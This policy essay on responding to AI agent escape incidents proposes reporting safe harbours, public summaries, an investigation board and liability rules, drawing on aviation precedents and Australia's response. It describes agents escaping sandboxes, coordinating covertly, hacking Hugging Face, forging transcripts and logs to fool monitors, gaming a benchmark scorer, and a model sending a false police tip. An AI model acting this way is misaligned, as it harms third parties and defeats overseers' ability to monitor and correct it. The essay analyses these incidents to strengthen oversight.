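The memo may offer AI developers little, even at federal level. It covers cybersecurity, so the Medicare breach would plausibly have qualified, but the false police tip would not. It also rewards voluntary reports, while the same administration insisted in October that reporting escapes was "not optional". These positions are compatible for now because no federal statute clearly requires the reports. Once a statute does, a safe harbour for voluntary reports will no longer apply, and Congress will have to write the protection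 into the new law.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

People who want safe harbours for AI companies often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the approach in much the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

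The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the system.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what went wrong. A strip on the form has the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, normally within a few days, and can call the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the strip back with a date stamp and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details, and many of the reports go into a database that anyone can search. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts somebody who can fix it.

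The returned strip is valuable. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can produce the strip and avoid a fine or a suspension, on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

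The FAA can still record the violation, but its rules bar it from using the reports themselves in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names included.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It would be hard to prove how many crashes the reports have prevented. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them and nobody checks most of the details.

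### How much of this applies to AI companies

Aviation's protection for reports excludes accidents, which limits the comparison. The attack on Hugging Face was much closer to an accident than to a near-miss, since the agents ran code on another company's servers and took private files. Aviation's example therefore supports protecting a report about agents that almost got out, but it gives little reason to forgive a company whose agents did get out and harmed someone.

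Removing names would also do little to hide the source of a report, because so few companies could have written it. An employee who sent a report would be even easier to identify. If an anonymous report described agents in a hacking test leaving one another notes on a shared internal server, the sender would be one of perhaps only a dozen people who had seen the notes.

NASA's scheme offers individual pilots something they badly want, which is to keep flying. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a similar scheme would have to protect them against dismissal and against lawsuits for breaking a confidentiality agreement. That protection would be worth having, but it would not make their employers more forthcoming.

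The FAA's separate programme for airlines is the better comparison. An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it promptly and before the FAA finds out by other means, stops it at once, and makes a lasting repair. The disclosure names the airline. Because the protection depends on what the airline does rather than on anonymity, it works even with a small number of well-known companies.

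That programme has also failed in a way that AI regulators should study. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft on about 60,000 flights without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then kept some of them in service for another week. The programme's rules were sensible enough, but an FAA supervisor who was too friendly with the airline did not apply them and accepted the disclosure. Two of the agency's inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

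### Protecting the report but not the conduct

The Southwest case supports the main fear about safe harbours, which is that they excuse negligence. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects to a Senate proposal that would limit both technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. The objection is strong in the AI cases, because a company that ignored a warning in May should not be able to escape liability by filing a report in July.

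The usual approach, which CIRCIA takes, is to protect the report from legal action but not the conduct it describes. If this rule had applied to the Medicare breach and somebody had sued OpenAI over the breach in an American court, any report of it would have been protected, but OpenAI could still have been held liable for its conduct.

| Document | Could the plaintiff obtain it? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's log of its actions in June | Yes |
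| Engineers' messages on finding the breach in August | Yes |
| Drafts of the report to the government | No |
| The report itself | No |
| OpenAI's public apology | Yes |

The plaintiff would lose a convenient summary but keep the underlying facts. That seems a reasonable trade for a candid report, and it addresses most of the objection about negligence.

If the law protects documents prepared for an incident report, a company could carry out its whole investigation as "preparation", so that the only clear explanation of what went wrong is in protected documents. CIRCIA limits this by protecting only documents created *solely* for the report, but a company with good lawyers can label its documents that way. A better defence is to require companies to keep logs and write an internal analysis of causes in any case, as a normal part of running agents. Those records would then exist for an ordinary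 business reason, and a court could demand them.

The other difficulty is that a regulator can use a report to find other evidence, even if it never quotes the report. If an agency reads that an engineer raised the alarm on 28 May, it can ask for that engineer's messages and build a case from them. A law could forbid this too, but the agency would then have to prove in every case that it had found its evidence independently, and one early report could block a justified fine. It is better to allow this use of reports, although it will make companies somewhat less candid, and nobody knows by how much.

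Regulators should always be free to use a report to stop an ongoing danger. Legislators should state explicitly that an agency may halt a test even if it learned of the test from the developer.

The people an agent has harmed need facts more urgently than regulators do. Services Australia needed to know which interface was vulnerable, whatever protection OpenAI's report had. Confidentiality rules should not let a developer withhold such facts from a victim just because they also appear in a protected report.

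### Losing protection for late reports

Putting a deadline on the safe harbour gives companies a reason to report promptly. NASA's system has a deadline, and CIRCIA in effect has one too. Under CISA's proposed rule, a company that hands over information only after a subpoena loses the law's protections, and CISA can pass that information to prosecutors or regulators.

A single cut-off for protection gives a company that misses it less reason to report at all. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August. If protection had depended on an alert within 24 hours, it would have expired on 12 August, after which the company would have gained no more by reporting that week than by reporting in September or never. Penalties for failing to report would still have given it a reason to report, but only if it thought someone might find out about the breach.

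Protection should therefore decrease in steps the longer a company takes to report. A company that reported within 24 hours could get full protection, including lower penalties for inadvertent breaches of the rules. One that reported later but within 15 days would lose the reduction in penalties, but its report would still be excluded from evidence. After 15 days, a company would keep only the exemption from public-records requests, which protects the victims' security as well as the company's secrets. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 30 days after the discovery, so it would have kept only that exemption.

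The time should run from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as with the reporting deadline, so that a company does not lose its protection by searching old logs. But a developer that skipped required log searches should not benefit from its ignorance.

The FAA's condition that an airline must come forward before the agency finds out also needs adjusting. It would work well in the Gemini case, where Google told the public about the hacks only when a newspaper called, but it would be unfair in the Hugging Face case, where the authorities knew about the attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The fairer test is whether the developer came forward before learning that someone else had traced the incident to its agent.

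A dishonest report should get no protection. If a company knowingly leaves out that its staff had seen the problem weeks earlier, it has broken the terms on which reports are protected, and a court should be able to see the report to decide whether the company did so.

### What the public should be told

Only the agency that receives a confidential report can learn from it. Fischer and Presta note that companies currently decide how, when and what to report, and companies also decide what to publish. Some have published a lot. GovAI credits the voluntary investigations of cases such as Hugging Face with finding concrete lessons for building safer systems, but adds that their limited scope left important questions open. Reuters notes that in other cases companies disclosed an escape only after independent researchers had discovered it. A secrecy rule that made those researchers' work harder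 would weaken one of the few checks on companies' accounts.

Existing rules require little public disclosure. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The state decided that the Hugging Face attack was not such an incident, so the first report may contain almost nothing. Even a full report would be of limited use, because a line such as "Two developers reported loss of control" would not help an engineer decide whether to search for message boards, and readers would guess the developers' names anyway. The EU Code calls for companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports in some circumstances, but neither the Code nor the AI Act requires a public account of each serious incident.

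Aviation publishes the event and hides the person. With so few developers, a public record of AI incidents should do nearly the opposite, and name the company while holding back the details that would help somebody repeat the attack. Each confidential report would have a public summary of a page or so, which would give:

- the developer, and the model if it is already on sale
- the dates on which the incident began, the company discovered it and the government heard
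- the limit that the agent broke, in general terms
- the kinds of organisation affected, with names only if they agree or are already public
- whether the company has fixed the problem

The public record would leave out how the agent got out of its sandbox, the full log of its actions, personal information and employees' names. If such a record had covered the police tip, the public would have learned that a model sent a false accusation to a police force and that Anthropic took weeks to notice, but not whom the model accused.

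The summary needs its own deadline, or companies will promise to publish it when the investigation ends and then keep investigating. Thirty days after the first alert would be a reasonable default. An alert on 12 August about the Medicare breach would have made the summary due on 11 September, 13 days before the Prime Minister announced the breach. The agency could allow a delay while a security hole remained open, but it should limit the delay and disclose that it is withholding something. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the same limit would suit most escapes, though a true national emergency might need longer.

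A public summary would give plaintiffs some of the information that confidential reporting was meant to keep from them, and companies will object to this. The law could provide that the summary is not an admission of fault, and a page of dates and general facts contains much less than a plaintiff can get through discovery. The more serious worry is that companies would write summaries too vague to learn from. The agency could check each summary against the full report and correct any that misled. It should have the power to publish corrections without the company's consent.

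### Access for researchers

Even good summaries would leave out what researchers most need, which is the agents' instructions and logs. To test whether agents exceed their limits mainly when they get stuck, someone would have to read these for many cases, including those in which the agent got stuck but stayed within its limits. The agency's staff could do some of this work, but they will have emergencies to deal with, and an agency is not the best judge of whether its own advice is working.

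The EU's Digital Services Act provides a model from another field. Under the Act, researchers vetted by a regulator can access internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A similar scheme for AI could let vetted researchers read full incident reports on the agency's computers, with victims' personal data removed, and publish their findings after a short check for dangerous technical detail. Developers should be allowed to point out security problems in a draft, but not to veto conclusions that embarrass them.

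Researchers with access to these reports could leak a working method of escape or have a laptop stolen. Keeping the files on the agency's machines reduces this risk. The agency could also withhold the most dangerous reports for a fixed period, while still telling researchers that each one exists and what type of incident it concerns. Researchers would then know how much of the record was missing from their counts.

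## What the government should do once a report arrives

The attack on Hugging Face is the best case for working out what an agency that receives a report should do, because outsiders have examined it more closely than any other escape. The table lists the main steps and whether anyone took them. No agency ran the response, so the companies took most of the steps.

| When | Step | Taken in the Hugging Face case? |
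| --- | --- | --- |
| First hours | Confirm that the agents have stopped | Late: Hugging Face shut them out by 13 July, but OpenAI began halting the tests only on 19 July |
| First hours | Rank the severity | No: there was no shared scale |
| First hours | Identify and warn those affected | Partly: Hugging Face warned its users on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed more victims in late July and August |
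| First hours | Order the developer to keep evidence | No known order; OpenAI kept transcripts by its own choice |
| First days | Help the victims | Partly: OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated together |
| First days | Alert other developers | Partly: OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July |
| Following weeks | Find the causes | Partly: OpenAI and an outside team each published a report on 26 August |
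| Following weeks | Decide on enforcement | Under way: California has sued, and the EU is still asking questions |
| Following weeks | Check the repair before the tests resume | No known outside check |

### The first hours

The desk should first ask whether the agents have stopped, and should not rely on the victim's answer alone. From Hugging Face's side, the attack looked finished by 13 July. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. The desk would need the developer to say how many copies were running, where they were and how the developer knew.

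It would also have to ask what the agents had left behind. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the 956 secrets the agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. Until a company replaces such credentials, another agent or a human thief can use them. Agents' notes are a similar hazard, because a later agent could find them and continue the earlier agents' work. A September letter from the US Senate to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases, refers to nearly 20,000 covert messages that the company's agents posted on public websites.

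CISA, which should run the desk, cannot order a developer to stop a test. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. That power would probably not have shortened the July attack, because OpenAI halted the tests itself once it understood what was happening. It would matter if a developer denied the agents were its own or refused to interrupt an expensive training run. An emergency order could lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended it.

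Ranking the severity should take minutes, since at this stage the rank mainly determines whom to alert. An agent that is still active or has working passwords should get the highest rank, even if it has done no damage yet.

Preserving evidence is hard because the agents may have tampered with it. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and that more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained such forgeries. All the forgeries they saw were easy-to-notice tests of the method. The agents also altered some activity logs but, as far as the investigators could see, did not alter the original records from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. The desk should therefore have the developer immediately copy the original records to storage that no agent can change.

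If the developer switches an agent off first, it may lose the agent's working memory, so it is usually better to cut the network connection, copy the memory and then shut the agent down. If the agent is inside a hospital's systems, the developer should shut it down immediately, even if the memory is lost.

The model is evidence too, so a preservation order should require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can run on machines with no outside connection. OpenAI wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model from research access. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from questioning the model or testing whether it would do the same thing again. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. For escapes, companies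 should also keep staff messages about earlier warnings.

### Notice and help for victims

Parnes criticises the federal Key Practices for leaving victims exposed, and this is largely right. Of the ten practices, only "Coordinate with Affected Parties" is mainly about victims, and its advice is for developers. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to open a channel for reports from outsiders, but the practices are not written for an outsider who uses that channel and gets no answer. The agencies say they wrote for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and nobody has written a companion document for outsiders.

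CISA could write a two-page guide that tells small organisations which logs to save, whom to call, and what to ask the developer for. It should also warn that blocking one address may not end the intrusion, because hundreds of agents can share what they learn.

The developer should notify victims in writing, and the agency should also phone them. An email that says an AI agent has been inside your server and asks you to call a number looks like a scam. A call from CISA would confirm whether the email was real. The developer knows the technical facts, so it should send its notice without waiting for the agency.

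After that, the victim mostly needs the developer's records. Hugging Face had to reconstruct roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, although OpenAI held transcripts of what many of the agents had done. Within a day or two, a developer should give each victim the records that concern that victim's systems, with other victims' details removed. Small organisations may also need someone to read the records for them, and CISA could do that.

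OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories, so copies may have ended up in OpenAI's files, in transcripts and on the agents' message board. Hugging Face would presumably want the stolen data deleted, while investigators would want it kept. The developer could seal the copies, give investigators access and delete them when the case closes. It should also confirm in writing that it will not train models on them, because a company that routinely trains on its agents' transcripts might otherwise do so.

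Somebody also has to pay for the clean-up, and American law on oil spills offers a useful model. The company responsible for a spill must pay for the clean-up and certain losses, whether or not it was negligent. If it has not settled a claim within 90 days, the claimant can sue or apply to a public fund, which can recover the money from the company. Under a similar rule for AI escapes, a volunteer wiki could recover the cost of a weekend's work without having to prove negligence. Developers would object that some victims had poor security. Capping the amount that victims can claim without proving fault would partly address that objection.

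When an incident involves no break-in, the government should help victims by correcting the record. After the false tip in Philadelphia, the police needed to find every file the tip had reached and mark the tip as false. If officers had questioned the person the model accused, the police or the developer should also have told that person that the tip was false. The accused person is the victim most likely to be forgotten, because neither the developer nor the police would want to make that call.

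### Alerting other developers

Other companies may have the same fault in their systems. According to Greenblatt, the agents set up their July message board in Artifactory, a product that many companies use to store software packages. An agency could have sent every large developer a short warning to check whether agents in separate sandboxes could write to a shared package store. It could have done this without naming the model or waiting for an investigation to finish.

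A warning about the test itself might have been more valuable. ExploitGym is a public benchmark, so other developers may be running it. According to a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. Any developer that assigns impossible tasks to agents trained in hacking and then leaves them alone for days is taking a risk.

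OpenAI published its preliminary findings on 21 July partly "to help defenders understand what happened" (*Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*). A public post reaches everyone, including criminals, so it must leave out flaws they could use. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had found a previously unknown vulnerability. When a report reveals such a flaw, the agency should tell the maker of the vulnerable software first, then send developers a private alert with more detail than the public post.

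### Checking the repair

OpenAI's investigation found at least one cause that no security patch would remove. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and OpenAI sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and was rewarded for completing the task.

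At least three things therefore need repair: the shared package store, the impossible tasks and the training rewards. If OpenAI had fixed only the store, the agents might have found another way to talk to one another. The agency should ask the developer to list the causes it has found, the repair for each and the evidence that the repair works.

The best evidence is a rerun. The developer would give the same kind of agent the same kind of task, in a sealed environment with imitation websites and fake passwords, and count how many agents tried to leave. If none of 300 agents tries, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 attempts over a million tasks. The rule also assumes that the agents act independently, which OpenAI's did not. A rerun should therefore let agents communicate in at least some trials, and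 it should be larger when an escape could do more harm.

The July case also shows the risk of restarting too soon, since the attack came within days of OpenAI resuming its tests after the outage. "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming" is now one of the ten federal practices, but it is voluntary. For the most severe incidents, the law should require the developer to get the agency's agreement before resuming that type of test. For other incidents, a signed statement from someone outside the team that ran the test could be enough. Stopping all of a company's work after every escape would be excessive and would give staff a strong reason not to report escapes.

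### The company and its invited guests

OpenAI had the best access to the facts and used it fairly quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page account from the company. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The account was candid about the training rewards, which nobody outside the company could easily have discovered.

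But a company that investigates itself also chooses what to investigate. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke with OpenAI staff. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then let them return twice. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models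 to read the material.

The team found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. The agents spent the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and the agents' most common reason for joining it was to learn how the test's scoring worked. They put much more work into fooling the automatic scorer than into deceiving people. An engineer trying to prevent another attack would learn more from these findings than from a list of the servers the agents entered.

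But some of the limits were severe. OpenAI confined the inquiry to one week and to the agents' behaviour. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation or its repairs. Commenters on LessWrong objected that OpenAI could redact the report and that METR depends on its goodwill for access to future incidents. They also pointed out that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though that model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators themselves had recorded a case where an AI reader failed to describe plainly deceptive behaviour as deceptive.

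The report contained plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, including the number of agents, so the critic who said nobody could call it independent in any sense was too harsh. But it explained what the agents did far better than why the company let it happen, and OpenAI had chosen which of those questions the team could ask. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

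In late July, a month before publishing this report, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would suit mid-level incidents if the rules for access were set in advance. The developer could still object to publishing a security flaw, but it should not choose the dates or the questions.

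### The EU AI Office's inquiry

A regulator can request more information than a company volunteers. The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined solely for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request.

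The European Commission is the regulator with the strongest powers, but it had not formally opened a case by early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission said it had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

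The Act exempts research activities, so the dispute over whether it covers models still in testing also affects the inquiry. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies persuade a court that it cannot, the inquiry may lead to a ruling on what counts as "research" without explaining much about why the agents escaped.

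California has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. Its complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Either way, an office that can demand documents may still lack staff who can understand them. Congress has similar limits. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions as part of a subcommittee investigation, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Such questions can expose a false statement, but senators' staff cannot easily rerun a model.

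### A standing investigation board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could open a case only when clear triggers were met, and each case would be limited to the incident. One agency would have priority so that a company did not face five investigations at once. Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

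The transport board offers other useful lessons. It investigates causes without assigning blame, and its conclusions about probable cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. It lets manufacturers take part in the technical work, because they know the aircraft best, but it controls what they may publish. Its full investigations often take one to two years, which would be far too slow for AI, since the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. But the board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations at any time. An AI board should do both and aim to finish most cases within six months.

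The United States briefly had something similar for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with officials and industry experts as members. Its best-known report examined how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board found that the intrusion was preventable, and that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation of the cause on its website for months after admitting the error to the board, correcting it only after repeated questions.

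That is the best argument for such a board, because no company would have volunteered this finding about itself. But the Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, its members had other jobs, and some of them worked for technology companies. It completed only three reviews. In January 2025, the department dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

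An AI board would therefore need full-time investigators, subpoena power and members whom an administration could not dismiss at will. All of that requires a statute, but the White House could set up a weaker board by executive order in the meantime, though developers would again decide how much to show it. One company alone has had more than 80 losses of control, so the board could not investigate every case. It should take perhaps ten of the most serious cases a year, leave the next most serious to invited outsiders, and let developers investigate the rest, which would be most of them.

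### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) correctly says that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony, but the comparison leaves out intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that someone *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack a test program. Nothing in the public record suggests that any of them intended the agents to hack Hugging Face, and prosecutors cannot charge a model.

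The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally gained access first. It may have been reckless to ignore the warnings in May, but that would not meet the access requirement. Prosecutors would have a much better case if engineers saw their agents inside another company's servers and let them carry on in order to see what would happen.

Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents escape and hack. That fairly describes what has happened so far, but civil law could change it. A victim could sue for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. After more than 80 losses of control, the next one would be very foreseeable. But courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and many victims have lost only staff time. The hacking law also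 lets victims sue, but it rules out claims over the negligent design of software.

California is trying another route by suing OpenAI. The state argues that the company misled the public about its safeguards, which would break California's law on unfair business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal claim that cities have used against polluters. The unfair-practices law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting misled customers instead could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and it has asked the judge to order changes. The order may matter more than the money, because it could require monitoring that no statute yet requires. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit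 singles the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

The Justice Department formed its own AI task force in November. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The task force could give prosecutors in different offices one place to learn how agents work, but it cannot remove the requirement to prove intent. Its most useful tool against a developer may be the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that lie to get paid. That law might apply if a company sold models to the government while misrepresenting how it contained them. Companies may be less candid in what they report to the Super Intelligence Force because of its link to the task force.

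### The argument over criminal penalties

Some people want to go further and make breaking guardrails punishable by prison. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research firm World Wide Worx, told Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, that guardrails won't work otherwise. A fine of a few million dollars is small for a company that spends billions on computing, and an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The US Clean Water Act, under which negligently discharging pollution can be a crime, is a precedent for punishing carelessness.

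The case against criminal liability is that it would make people hide incidents. An engineer who might go to prison over what the company's logs contain has good reason not to search them. Prosecutors might also charge the person who configured the sandbox instead of the executive who set the deadline, because that person is easier to identify. And there is no agreed standard yet for what a careful developer does. NIST is still writing one, so it is hard to justify imprisoning someone for falling below it.

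Criminal penalties make more sense for what people do after an escape. Destroying logs to obstruct a federal investigation is already a crime, as is knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of covering up a data breach he had not caused while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. A law on control incidents could make it an offence to knowingly conceal an incident or to restart a test in defiance of a stop order. Neither offence would pose much risk to an honest engineer. Once there are settled standards for containing agents, Congress could reconsider an offence for recklessly ignoring them.

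### What pooled reports could show

By comparing many incidents, an agency could look for causes that no single case can establish. For example, it could test whether being stuck leads agents to break out. The tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this difference may only reflect time, because an agent that finishes quickly has no reason to visit a message board. With records from several companies, researchers could account for this by comparing agents that had worked for equally long.

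To make reports comparable, companies have to record the same things in the same way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes sorting causes by whether they lie in the system itself, its surroundings or the agent's mistakes in reasoning. The Hugging Face attack had all three: training rewards, a shared package store, and a wrong belief about how OpenAI would score the test. If one company recorded it only as a sandbox failure and another recorded a similar event only as a training failure, nobody would notice the resemblance, so the form should let a company list several causes.

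Pooled reports are much worse at showing which company is safest. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 80 of them, while another has 200 and detects 40. The second would report half as many incidents despite having twice as many. Public totals already have this problem. Mawson writes that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held 30 incidents dating back to 2022, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) puts break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents into a single entry.

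An agency can estimate how many incidents a company has missed by having two teams search the same logs separately. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose one team finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so its 30 are probably about half the true total, which would be 60. Together the teams have found 50, so they have probably missed about ten. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same incidents, as they would if both used the same AI model to read the logs. The teams should therefore use models from different developers and check a sample of the logs by hand.

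Some findings should lead to changes in the tests. Maintainers of benchmarks such as ExploitGym could remove or label the impossible tasks, and developers could give agents a way to report that a task can't be done, with no penalty for using it. Developers could easily test whether this reduces escapes by trying it in a sealed environment before they change anything else.

Other findings belong in standards. NIST, for instance, could include a lesson about forged transcripts in the planned update of its incident response guidelines. But recommendations can go unheeded for years. When the transport safety board makes a recommendation to the US transport department, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. Congress could require NIST and developers to respond in the same way to recommendations from an AI board. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire under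 the White House accord could then check whether developers had carried out the recommendations they accepted.

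## Incidents that cross a border

In the Medicare case, an American company's agent got into an Australian government system, and the company alone decided when to tell the Australians, whom to contact and what to disclose. A single American reporting desk would have helped Services Australia only if its staff had then alerted the Australian government.

OpenAI delayed because it wanted to finish investigating. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company wrote to a security inbox because "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" (quoted in White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

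OpenAI also applied its own test of what to disclose. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company judged the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet the test because it "seemed consistent with public access". But the agents also tried to bypass the institute's access controls and failed, according to the OpenAI statement that *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length, and the institute would surely have wanted to know about the attempt.

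*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A country in that position depends on a foreign company's willingness to report the breach.

### Australia's response

Prime Minister Albanese's government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with several other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government initially withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The report is now on the department's website.

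PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, finding that Australia's incident procedures work well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The staff who opened OpenAI's email handled it as a tip about a software flaw, which supports the case for adding questions about AI to cyber incident forms.

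The recommendations are cautious. As Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) sets out, the government should "consider" requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour as well as hacks, to be reported within a set time. It should explore protecting people who report incidents and near-misses, along the lines of Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts how the government can use information that hacked companies give its cyber agencies. It should also explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

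Australian ministers also announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly". Developers would have to carry out risk assessments too, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia.

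None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not said how many hours "rapidly" means. Bot Mutiny cites a report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. When a reporter asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

The answer may depend on whether the bill covers unreleased models. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not cover the case that prompted it.

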